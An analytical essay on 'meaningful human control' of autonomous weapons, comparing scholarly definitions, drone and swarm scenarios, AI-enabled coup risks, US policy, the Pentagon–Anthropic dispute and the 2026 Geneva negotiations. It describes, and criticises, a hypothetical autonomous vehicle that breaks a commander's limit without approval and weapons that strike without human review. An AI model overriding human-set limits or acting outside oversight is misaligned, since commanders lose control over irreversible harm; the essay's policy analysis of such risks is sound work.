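Suppose a drone finds a rocket launcher. The launcher's fire on friendly troops is a reason to attack, and an approaching school bus is a reason to wait. A system that tracks these reasons would attack if the road were empty and hold fire if the bus appeared. An operator could see the bus and call off the strike, or the drone's software could recognise the bus and stop the strike itself. Tracking therefore doesn't require a person to approve each strike. It can also fail when a person has an abort button, for example if jamming blocks the signal.

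Tracing fails if knowledge and responsibility belong to different people. An engineer may understand why the software confuses farm trucks with military ones but have no say in where the army uses it, while the commander who would be held responsible for a strike doesn't know about the problem. Training the commander could fix this, as could giving the engineer a formal role in approving missions, provided the engineer was also held responsible for the approval.

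The weak point of tracking is that it depends on which reasons count as "relevant". A ruthless commander might want the launcher destroyed despite the bus, and a drone that obeyed would be responding to that commander's reasons. The condition works as a safeguard only if the relevant reasons include moral and legal ones that the commander would rather ignore. It is also hard to test, because engineers would have to list the reasons that might matter and check how the system responds to each.

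Johannes Himmelreich has a similar-sounding idea, "robust tracking control", which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) discuss in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. A commander has this control over an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, some order the commander could give would bring the outcome about, and it would not happen without that order. This concerns the commander's power over the result, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking concerns what the system responds to. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that commanders can claim such power only if they are confident that the battlefield resembles their picture of it. That confidence should fall as the area becomes more cluttered or more time passes after launch.

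### Limits that vary with the weapon

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross took a more practical approach in a joint 2020 report. They based human control on three kinds of limits: on the weapon's targets, on the environment where it operates, and on how far it may act without supervision. A commander might allow drones to attack only tanks, use them only where there are no civilians, and assign a supervisor who can stop them. A strict limit of one kind might make up for a loose one of another, but a long list of permitted targets is hard to justify in a town, even under close supervision.

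Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and argue that no single level of supervision suits every weapon. Fixing limits in advance works badly when unexpected targets or civilians appear. A ban on all autonomy would cover anti-missile guns that few people object to. Supervision with a veto becomes a formality if the weapon is fast enough. They want people to remain able to prevent the weapon's mistakes, to answer for crimes and to make the moral decision to use force, and they let the level of control depend on three kinds of fact:

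- what the weapon is for, including whether it attacks or defends, whether its users know the targets beforehand, and whether there are people in them
- where it operates, and especially whether civilians might be there
- how it works, including whether it searches for long periods, learns or swarms

They would write these facts into if-then rules. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and its surroundings are predictable enough, level 4 is acceptable. They would require level 1 or 2 for every weapon unless states have jointly agreed on an exception for that weapon and that use. They would consider level 3 for planned targets, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed, and for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. They reject level 5 unless the area and time are so narrow that a person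 has in effect chosen the targets.

Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish between missile attacks by who chooses the targets. If someone fires a salvo to destroy a specific line of tanks, that person has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The British Brimstone missile can also search for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has marked. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case, but conclude that the missile then makes the targeting decision. An earlier Brimstone could work only in its autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force sought a modification that lets a person select the target with a laser.

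### Five weapons under the same tests

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular weapons. Suppose the following:

- A submarine's crew identifies an enemy warship and fires a torpedo, which homes in on the ship with its own sonar. Nobody can recall it.
- A ship's close-in gun shoots down incoming missiles automatically in open sea. The crew has switched it on and can switch it off.
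- A loitering munition searches an area for enemy radar and dives at the first one it finds. Israel's Harpy NG can do this for up to nine hours.
- The twenty drones search for an hour, and the operator has thirty seconds on average to approve or reject each proposal.
- The same drones search for an hour, but the operator approves only the area, the time and the types of target. After that, nobody supervises them.

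Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the defence gun and the Harpy themselves. Most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Test | Torpedo | Defence gun | Loitering munition | Drones, each target approved | Drones, zone approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement on each attack | Passes | Passes only if one activation counts as one attack | Fails if the commander's information is out of date | Passes if the operator really checks | Fails, unless the hour counts as one attack |
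| Informed decision, enough information, design and training | Passes | Passes with a trained crew and a clear sky | Doubtful after the first few minutes | Doubtful at thirty seconds each | Passes only if someone knows the zone will stay empty |
| Level of supervision | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Tracking | Partial | Good against missiles | Poor | As good as the operator's review | Poor near civilians |
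| Tracing | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Limits on target, environment and supervision | Target and environment | All three | Mainly target | All three, but civilians may enter | Target and area only |
| Strict default with agreed exceptions | Passes | Passes as an exception | Fails | Needs an exception | Fails |

The torpedo causes the least disagreement because the crew that fired it chose the ship. Even so, it tracks reasons only partly, because it would still hit the warship if the ship surrendered after launch.

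The tests give different results for the gun because nobody decides to shoot at each missile. Article 36 wanted a positive human action to start an attack, and the gun's crew provides one only if switching it on counts as starting one long attack. In its 2013 paper, Article 36 acknowledged the usual defence of such guns, that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it works. It objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the gun because it shoots at objects and a person can override it. Their approval also depends on the surroundings. The Patriot batteries of 2003 also worked at level 4 in automatic mode, but they shared the sky with coalition aircraft, so a level that is acceptable for a ship alone at sea may not be acceptable there.

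Recognising the target is relatively easy for the loitering munition, because few civilian objects give off signals like those of a military radar. But an enemy could drive a mobile radar next to a school after the launch, and the munition would respond to the radar without detecting the school. The commander's information could be nine hours old by then. The same weapon launched five minutes before the expected strike would do much better on most of these tests.

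Having an operator approve each target may not provide enough control. To meet Article 36's standard, the operator must really consider each proposal, and thirty seconds may not be enough time. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, such approval (level 3) is not enough unless states agree an exception, and they count both long searches and swarming as reasons for more control. To reach level 2, the tablet could show several possible targets and have the operator pick one. That would help if the operator compared them, but it would also take more time.

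These writers disagree most about missions in which a human approves only the zone. The commander from the earlier comparison, who has watched an empty stretch of front line and releases the drones there for ten minutes, could satisfy Horowitz and Scharre's conditions. Roff and Moyes would object unless all the strikes belonged to one attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept the mission if ten minutes and a short stretch of road were narrow enough limits to make the targets the commander's own choice. The writers disagree less about an hour-long search near a village, which none of their tests clearly permits. The verdicts seem to depend more on the time between the last informed human judgement and the strike than on the number of approvals.

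### What an interface can supply

A tablet, headset or brain-computer interface can provide only part of what each definition requires.

| Test | What an interface can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement on each attack | The context of each target, and a separate action to start each attack | A rule for where one attack ends and the next begins |
| Informed decision, enough information, design and training | A clear question and whatever the sensors have recorded | Facts that no sensor recorded, proper testing, and training |
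| Level of supervision | A lock that prevents strikes without approval | The operator's attention |
| Tracking | A way for the operator to pass on a reason to stop | A response to that reason once the link has failed |
| Tracing | A record of who approved what, and what they saw | Understanding of the software, and a court or superior who will act on the record |
| Limits on target, environment and supervision | Settings for targets, area and time, and an abort command | Any guarantee that civilians will stay away |
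| Strict default with agreed exceptions | A menu that offers only the modes allowed in a given place | Agreement among states, and certainty that the place is as empty as the map suggests |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the software to give its operators understandable information about how it processes data, and reasons for each target it proposes. Roff and Moyes add that designers should have the practical user in mind and not "an ideal user in a lab". The drone operator's tablet might highlight the shape that the software took for a gun barrel when it classified a vehicle as a tank. The operator could then notice that the shape is a drainpipe on a trailer. Showing only the label "tank" and a percentage would not help the operator catch this error.

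A faster interface mainly improves the operator's ability to act, but most of these definitions require information and the time to use it, which are in shorter supply.

### Whether the phrase is too vague

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof points out that the phrase "meaningful human control" won broad support without any consensus on what it requires. Ekelhof (2019) writes in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a clear definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to solve the problem, or could even lead states to adopt bad policies.

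Article 36 (2016) answered that it had always presented "meaningful human control" as a way to structure the discussion. Amoroso and Tamburrini see some value in the ambiguity, because it let governments that could not agree on what "autonomous" means start discussing what people should still do. Other rules of war are also vague. Nobody can state in general how much civilian harm is "excessive", yet commanders have to apply the rule of proportionality.

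These replies justify using the phrase to begin negotiations, but they are less convincing as a defence of leaving it undefined in a treaty. Armies have manuals, training and past cases to help them apply proportionality, while a new duty of "meaningful" control would start with little of that. One government could claim to comply by setting a one-hour limit, and another by approving every target. A treaty would at least have to settle whether approving a zone can be enough, since most of the practical disagreement is about that.

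### Control that starts before the last decision

Ekelhof also criticizes the debate for ignoring how militaries already spread control across planning and command. Before a planned air strike, one group may study the target, another may estimate the civilian harm and a third may choose the weapon. A pilot who receives coordinates at the end of this process may know less about the target than any of them. Someone who looked for meaningful control only in what the pilot does, or in what a drone operator does on a tablet, would miss most of it.

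Roff and Moyes can accept much of this, since they expect different people to act at different points and count design, training and later accountability as parts of human control. They insist only that earlier decisions do not replace a judgement about the particular attack. The Dutch government has gone further with its "wider loop" approach, under which commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage.

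Amoroso and Tamburrini think this can work when planners know the targets in advance and can locate them with reasonable certainty. It works badly for targets that turn up during the mission. In the running example, the drones are searching for vehicles that nobody has found yet. The planners can judge the area and choose the types of target, but they can't weigh the harm from hitting a truck they don't know exists. Ekelhof's point is therefore a good reason to examine the whole process, but it gives little support for omitting the final judgement when the target is new.

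### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would replace the concept of meaningful human control. They define it broadly as a relationship in which an operator directly supervises a system and can intervene. In their view, it makes little sense to build an autonomous machine and then supervise it so closely that it can't use its autonomy. Close supervision also takes time and depends on communications that an enemy will try to disrupt.

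Hepworth and colleagues base their alternative on "mission command", a military philosophy with roots in the Prussian army. A commander explains a mission's purpose, its limits and the result wanted, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues would have commanders direct machines in a similar way. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, whose proposal was somewhat different. Devitt suggested that people give a weapon detailed instructions in advance for a range of situations, much as patients write directives about their future medical care.

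In a fictional worked example, a commander has to get an unconscious soldier to surgery and assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

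A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander but is in a communications dead zone, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander approves once the message arrives. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, because the vehicle broke a secondary limit to serve the main purpose of saving the soldier.

The example is persuasive for an ambulance but applies poorly to weapons. Suppose the commander has told the twenty drones to destroy rocket launchers and to ask before striking within 200 metres of a road. One drone finds a launcher 150 metres from a road, asks, and gets no answer. If it behaved like the vehicle, it would strike, because destroying launchers was the main purpose. The vehicle could probably have reversed its detour if the commander had objected, but nobody can reverse a strike.

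Mission command also relies on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues concede machines can't provide. They would replace it with the commander's confidence in a tested system, which can be reasonable when the task resembles the tests. But commanders also rely on human subordinates to recognise when an order no longer makes sense, and a subordinate who commits a crime can face a court.

Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a real gap in responsibility, because a chain of people always makes the decisions that lead to a weapon's deployment. They want accountability at the level of the military unit, which would make it easier to find out which organisation released a weapon and under what orders. This approach is weaker at addressing individual guilt. Amoroso and Tamburrini recall the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract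 entities".

Command and control also differ less than the new name suggests. Tracking and tracing do not require constant supervision, and Roff and Moyes allow "another system" or a process to intervene in time. Under mission command, a machine could choose its next attack because the attack serves the commander's general purpose, but stricter definitions of meaningful control, such as Roff and Moyes's, would not allow this.

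The proposal might work better for weapons if commanders separated the limits that a machine may relax from those it may not. The drones could choose their own routes, divide up the search and use more battery than planned, but they could never relax the rule about the road, even if nobody answered. A commander directing several groups would have to set such limits for each one and know each area well enough to set them properly.

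## Many weapons under few commanders

A commander could meet most definitions of meaningful human control and still use the weapons to murder people. Suppose the operator of the twenty drones reviews every proposed strike carefully, knows the area well and can call off any strike, but takes orders from a general who wants to kill the leaders of a protest. The operator's control makes those leaders less safe, because it makes the drones more likely to hit them. Their safety depends on who gives the orders and whether anyone can refuse them.

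### How few people a large attack needs

Armies have usually needed many people to kill on a large scale. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks autonomous weapons could change this. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) points out that a million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need more or less a whole state to support them. A million autonomous weapons would need "just a few people to acquire and program them".

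The argument is that human supervision limits how many strikes a few people can carry out. If each strike takes a minute of someone's attention, an attacker who wants 100,000 strikes in an hour needs about 1,700 people to review them. An attacker whose weapons need no supervision can carry out more strikes just by adding weapons. Russell (2022) describes a scenario, which he calls speculative, in which the owner of a shipping container holding a million tiny armed drones could send them all out at once.

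Russell also thinks people would find such weapons easier to use than nuclear ones, because they would leave valuable buildings standing and let an attacker choose victims by description, such as all males between 12 and 60 in a city. A conflict could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold. In an AFP interview carried by SpaceWar, he said small autonomous weapons were the most dangerous kind because terrorists could buy them by the million.

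Paul Scharre, who helped write the three conditions for meaningful control, was unimpressed by *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film that Russell helped make about this danger. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his list of four of the film's assumptions, which he found questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks.

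Scharre is probably right that a terrorist group would struggle to obtain a million drones and launch them together. Soon afterwards, he noted that attackers had sent 13 homemade drones, far fewer than a million, against a Russian air base in Syria, and he expected more such attacks. His last two assumptions matter much less if the attacker is a government, which can buy the weapons openly and already has people who know how to organise an attack.

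### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, would classify armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction if they move by themselves and select their own targets. Under that definition, a swarm whose operator approves every strike wouldn't count.

His first reason is that the harm a swarm can do has no fixed limit. Whatever number of deaths someone chooses as the threshold for mass destruction, an attacker can add drones until the swarm can kill more than that. As evidence that swarms can grow, Kallenborn cites Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But these were light-show drones, so they are weak evidence of what a swarm could do in an attack.

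His second reason is that such a swarm can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), he adds that even a very small error rate could produce many mistakes across 10,000 drones, and that drones sharing information can also spread mistakes. If one drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it might pass the error to all the others.

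Russell calls these weapons selective and Kallenborn calls them indiscriminate. Both can be right, because recognising a man is much easier than recognising a fighter. A swarm might therefore be selective enough to carry out a massacre but unable to tell fighters from civilians as reliably as lawful fighting requires.

But Kallenborn goes too far in calling the problem inherent. He accepts that telling military ships from civilian ones on the open ocean is easier than telling people apart on land, so the problem must depend partly on where the swarm operates. His definition also has no minimum size, so it would put three armed drones that select their own targets in the same class as a nuclear bomb. Yet he says a two-drone attack on a military base during a war probably shouldn't bring in outside forces, while 10,000 drones attacking civilians might. A workable classification would need a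 threshold for the number of drones or the harm they could do.

Classing these swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have legal effects. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty limit where states may place such weapons but do not define the term precisely, and Kallenborn wants both to cover these swarms. He also hopes the label would encourage export controls. One objection is that the term already covers weapons of very different power. *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (Kallenborn, 2020) reports the criticism that, before the Iraq war, the term led people to fear supposed chemical and biological weapons as if they were nuclear ones. Swarms also differ from nuclear weapons in their uses. According to a summary of one of Kallenborn's talks by START, a terrorism research centre, they could cause mass casualties but would probably not work well as strategic deterrents.

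### Soldiers who can refuse

A ruler who wants to crush a protest or ignore an election needs far fewer than a million drones. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a few people might seize a state with the help of AI. Its argument about soldiers runs roughly as follows:

1. Even dictators depend on other people to use force for them.
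2. Those people sometimes refuse, and rulers who expect a refusal hold back.
3. Machines could replace these people and obey a single person.
4. A ruler or senior officer with such machines could use force that soldiers would have refused to use.

The report is about AI much more capable than today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Replacing a whole army would require such AI, but it might not be needed to replace the people who fire the weapons in a single attack. A drone will strike whatever fits its settings, on the orders of anyone with valid access to it.

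History supports the second premise, with qualifications. Forethought cites the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. Their refusal didn't save the prosecutor, but the public learned from it what Nixon was doing. In August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In 1989, by contrast, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders led the troops in, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

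Refusal seems to work best when the ruler can't quickly find someone else to carry out the order. Sometimes a ruler, or a rival, needs very few people. Forethought's footnotes list successful coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana. These cases weaken the idea that plotters have needed broad support, though they did need everyone else who was armed not to intervene. Holding down a hostile population for months takes many more willing people, so replacing soldiers with machines would probably make the most difference there.

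Suppose twenty soldiers each fly one drone, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing an order to attack protesters. On average, two refuse and eighteen drones attack. If one soldier controls all twenty drones, the average is still eighteen, because there is a 90 per cent chance that all twenty attack and a 10 per cent chance that none do. But the chance that at least one person refuses falls from 88 per cent to 10 per cent. Anyone who refuses can warn the protesters, tell a journalist or persuade the others to refuse. It is also much easier for the general to find one willing soldier than twenty.

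In practice, soldiers rarely refuse orders independently of each other. They often wait to see what the others do, so twenty of them may all obey or all stop. A lone operator has to decide without seeing how other soldiers respond to the same order.

### Crews, older weapons and defences

All armed drones in use today need support staff, contrary to Russell's claim that a million autonomous weapons would need "no support personnel". They need the mechanics, launch crews and communications specialists described earlier, and someone has to find out where the targets live. All of these people could refuse too, and a strike by the technicians might ground the drones within days.

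Support workers know less than a pilot does, however. A mechanic who charges a drone's battery may not know that it will attack a crowd the next day. The need for support limits how fast a few people could build up a huge force, but it only partly replaces the soldier who sees the target and refuses to attack.

States also concentrated command long before drones. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, but officers still have to carry out the order, and missile crews work in pairs so that nobody can launch alone. Nuclear weapons are also nearly useless for controlling a country, since a ruler can't govern from a capital they have destroyed, whereas small drones could kill six people on one street and leave the rest of the city working. The nuclear precedent suggests that states can tolerate concentrated command if they build strict procedures around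 it, but it is weak evidence that they can do so without them.

Defenders will adapt as well. Kallenborn thinks states might hang nets everywhere if such drones became common, but that attackers could adapt in turn. He adds that the little evidence from real attacks is unreliable. After the 2018 attack in Syria, Russia said it had defeated the drones, while a rebel movement claimed to have destroyed an air-defence launcher worth $400 million. States are likely to protect air bases before apartment blocks. In a coup, the plotters might also control the defences.

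Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that fewer soldiers will die if fewer are at the front. Russell replies that if robots could settle wars without bloodshed, "we could also settle wars by playing tiddlywinks", and that wars end when death and destruction become unbearable for at least one side. But an army that sends a drone instead of a platoon does spare the platoon, and some wars end because one side runs out of equipment or loses ground. His better point is that more precise weapons could still kill more civilians if armies used them more often or in different places. Leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may well use force more readily.

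### Ways to share command

States could make it harder for one person to misuse a large number of weapons. The following safeguards stop different kinds of abuse, and some would slow an army down much more than others.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | How it can fail | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people must authorise an attack | One operator who is malicious, mistaken or under threat | The same superior picks both people | One delay at launch, or a delay for every strike |
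| Separate control of launch and targeting | The people who hold the drones choosing victims by themselves | Both groups obey one commander | High when targets move, because every change involves both groups |
| A cap on weapons per operator | One operator launching a very large attack | A commander gives many operators the same order | None per strike, but the army needs more operators |
| Tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later alteration | Secret use and false denials | Nobody with power acts on the record | Almost none |
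| A legal duty to refuse | Orders that the operator can see are criminal | The operator sees too little or fears punishment | None until someone refuses |
| Outside audit | Hidden commands and settings that favour one person | A software update changes what the auditors checked | Perhaps months before deployment, none in combat |

Logs and audits interfere little with combat, but they depend on courts, a parliament or a free press. A general who has already seized power has little to fear from an accurate log. The first three safeguards can stop an attack before it begins or while it is under way, so they interfere with combat more.

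Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly criminal orders, and Forethought similarly proposes training machines to refuse illegal ones. It also suggests a simpler rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens. Training weapons to refuse illegal orders conflicts with the demand for human control, because a weapon that decides which orders are lawful might disobey a lawful one. A ruler might also find a legal loophole that the software accepts. The simpler rule leaves less to interpret, though Forethought concedes that it could also have dangerous edge cases.

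For large groups of weapons, Forethought proposes either that different groups report to different officers or that several officials must approve each order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. The twenty drones can show roughly how great the drawbacks of a cap and a second authorisation would be.

If each review takes a minute, one operator can handle about seven drones, as calculated earlier. A cap of seven drones per operator would divide the twenty drones among three operators. It would not delay any strike, and reviews would go faster than with one overloaded operator. A rogue operator could misuse seven drones instead of twenty. The cap would have to be part of the system that gives operators access to the drones, so that the general could not change it in a menu.

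If a fourth person had to confirm every strike, and the three operators together approved one proposal in six, this person would receive 20 of the hour's 120 proposals. At a minute each, the review load would be 0.33 and the average wait, by the earlier formula, 15 seconds. Each approved strike would come about 75 seconds later. That delay would matter little if the target were a parked truck, but a great deal if it were a rocket launcher about to fire. The army could avoid the delay by having two people authorise the whole mission at launch, but the second person would then know nothing about the individual targets.

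If each of the four has the same 10 per cent chance of refusing as the single operator, the chance that at least one refuses is 34 per cent. The person who confirms the strikes could also single-handedly block all twenty drones. These gains shrink if the general picks all four for their loyalty. The person who confirms should therefore belong to a different chain of command, ideally one where the general has no say over promotions.

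A cap would have a much larger effect on the attack that Russell fears. At seven drones per operator, a million drones would need about 143,000 operators, so the attack would again require an army. But a government planning a massacre would be unlikely to respect the cap, and outsiders could not tell from the drones how many people were directing them.

Partly for this reason, some participants in the debate have considered limiting the weapons instead of the operators. Russell describes a meeting in late 2019, convened by the physicist Max Tegmark, at which supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed a ban on those below a minimum weight and explosive payload. Their precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. The ban would rule out the cheapest swarms but let states keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft.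 Inspectors could also check a drone's weight more easily than its chain of command. Russell considers such a ban better than nothing, but he expects manufacturers to keep pushing against the limit and a black market to appear. The ban would also do little about the general with twenty drones, who could buy larger ones.

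## National policies and the treaty talks

A cap on the number of weapons per operator, or a requirement for a second authorisation, binds an army only if its government or a treaty imposes it. The United States has had a public policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and states have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014. The main military powers all say they want some form of human control or judgement over these weapons, but they have not accepted an international rule that a person must approve each strike.

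### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but sets no minimum. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the American government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. An operator can exercise that judgement when activating the weapon, and so could release the twenty drones for an hour without seeing any of the 120 proposals and still comply, if the tests, the mission's limits and the commander's knowledge of the area justified the release.

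The United States has chosen a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, while the directive contains no such commitment for conventional weapons.

It does require senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice. Under the 2023 edition, two under secretaries of defense (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development starts. A second approval is needed before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research. The reviewers check that the design allows for human judgement, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that lawyers have examined it. If the military need is urgent,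 the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects rather than people. The twenty drones count as semi-autonomous, and so need no review, if they can strike only after the operator approves. They do need a review if they strike unless the operator objects, because they are hunting for trucks rather than defending a base, ship or vehicle.

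These categories do not depend on how many drones each operator controls. An army could go from one drone per operator to twenty without a senior review, as long as someone still tapped "approve", although that person would have far less time for each target.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon had published none by late September.

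### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who decides how the military may use a language model. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence but said current models were too unreliable to run them. The Pentagon replied that it didn't want AI weapons without human involvement either, but that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. It then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

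The dispute mattered even if neither side wanted the weapons. The directive allows fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's clause would have been stricter than American policy, while a contract for "all lawful purposes" would let the Pentagon change its mind without asking anyone.

A supplier's contract is still a poor place for such a rule, because it covers only one company's product and a competitor can accept the terms the first refused. Anthropic's objection was also mainly about reliability, so it would weaken as models improved, while an objection based on dignity or responsibility would not.

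### What governments say they want

Several governments stated their positions at a preparatory meeting a week after the Geneva experts finished their report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. The table combines the governments' statements with older policies.

| State | Human control | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|
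| United States | "Appropriate levels" of judgement | Opposed |
| Russia | Important, but each state should choose its form | Opposed |
| China | Objects to a narrow class of weapons that nobody can stop | Supports developing rules by consensus within the CCW |
| Israel | Judgement suited to the context | Opposed |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Wants CCW work with broad support; did not call for a treaty |
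| Türkiye | No new standard beyond existing law | Opposed |
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control | Wants a binding protocol |

Russia told the meeting that human control is an important way to ensure compliance with the law, and that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing case for further restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. If every state may choose its own form of control, a state could decide that picking a petrol station on a map is enough control. If the Ukrainian account is right, Russian forces chose a target in roughly this way for the strike on Zaporizhzhia, two months before the meeting.

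China has sounded more favourable to a ban than the other large powers, but it defines the weapons so narrowly that a ban would cover few of them. Its 2018 paper listed five features of such a weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it learns in ways people do not expect. An abort command would probably exclude the twenty drones from this definition, even if the operator never used it.

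Türkiye, where the manufacturer of the Kargu-2 is based, stated most explicitly what it did not accept. Hours before the experts adopted their report, it stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement should not require "constant direct human control" throughout a weapon's use. According to the United Nations transcript, it also said the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It also did not want the report to oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

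Austria told the preparatory meeting that settling the remaining disagreements required work towards a concrete result, not another mandate for discussion. It wanted a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

Russia and Austria both endorse human control, but Russia would leave each army to arrange it for itself, while Austria treats it as a standard to which other states could hold an army, so more agreement on the phrase would do little to bring their positions closer.

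### Three drafts of the same idea

The Geneva experts worked from a "rolling text" that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025 became the basis for a draft report circulated on 7 July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed to it. The agreement is officially dated Friday 4 September, but delegates "stopped the clock" and finished early on Saturday.

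The July column below is based on the ICRC's working paper and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session. The last column is based on the chair's presentation of the adopted report, Human Rights Watch's account of it and statements from the final days.

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
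| Standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | Applicable international law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Assessment by a person | A human assesses legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | A human can assess legal and ethical compliance | No reference to ethics |
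| Limits on use | Types of target, duration, area, number of engagements | The same limits | No deletion reported |
| Changes during a mission | The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without a human | Only a human can change targets and mission parameters | Türkiye understood the clause to allow autonomy within parameters a human had authorised |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Deactivation or neutralisation | No deletion reported |
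| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not named, but people must understand the weapon's capabilities and effects | Required | Removed; it must be possible to understand the weapon's use and effects |
| Making or stockpiling weapons that can't be used lawfully | Barred, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Barred | Removed |

With the new word order in the first row, "human" describes only the judgement, so "control" could include control by software. Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to attach "human" to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the original wording but accepted the new version because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If Greece is right, the change does little harm. None of the three versions uses "meaningful", which the ICRC kept in the title of its statement *Autonomous weapons*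 (2026) to the November conference.

The second row is harder to judge. Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text refers only to IHL and no longer to all international law. In the chair's summary, however, human control is meant to support compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That phrase could include some human rights law, because the International Court of Justice has held that human rights law still applies in wartime. It would probably not cover police use of such a weapon in peacetime.

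Most of the measures are recommendations, which the December text lists under "States should ensure". Delegations argued over every stronger verb, and Türkiye insisted that "must" reflects only duties a state already has. Adopting the report created no new legal obligations.

### What disappeared in the last week

*The Washington Post* reported, according to the New Voice of Ukraine, that the United States and Russia had removed predictability, reliability, ethical considerations and human review of targets from the text. Human Rights Watch confirms the first three deletions. It also lists explainability, traceability and references to design and development as deleted, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

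Its account does not mention removing human review of targets, and the December text never required a person to review each target. The closest provision was a human assessment of legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". A commander could make that assessment once, before launch. The *Post* may have meant a cut to this clause. If so, the experts weakened a useful duty, but that duty would not have kept the tablet's operator in the loop.

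The predictability requirement has a shorter history than the criticism suggests. The four terms were not in the December text. They were in the July draft, and the ICRC especially wanted to keep them, but they were gone by the time of adoption. On 3 September the chair explained that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms of IHL, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had tried to save the passage by explaining what the terms meant in this context.

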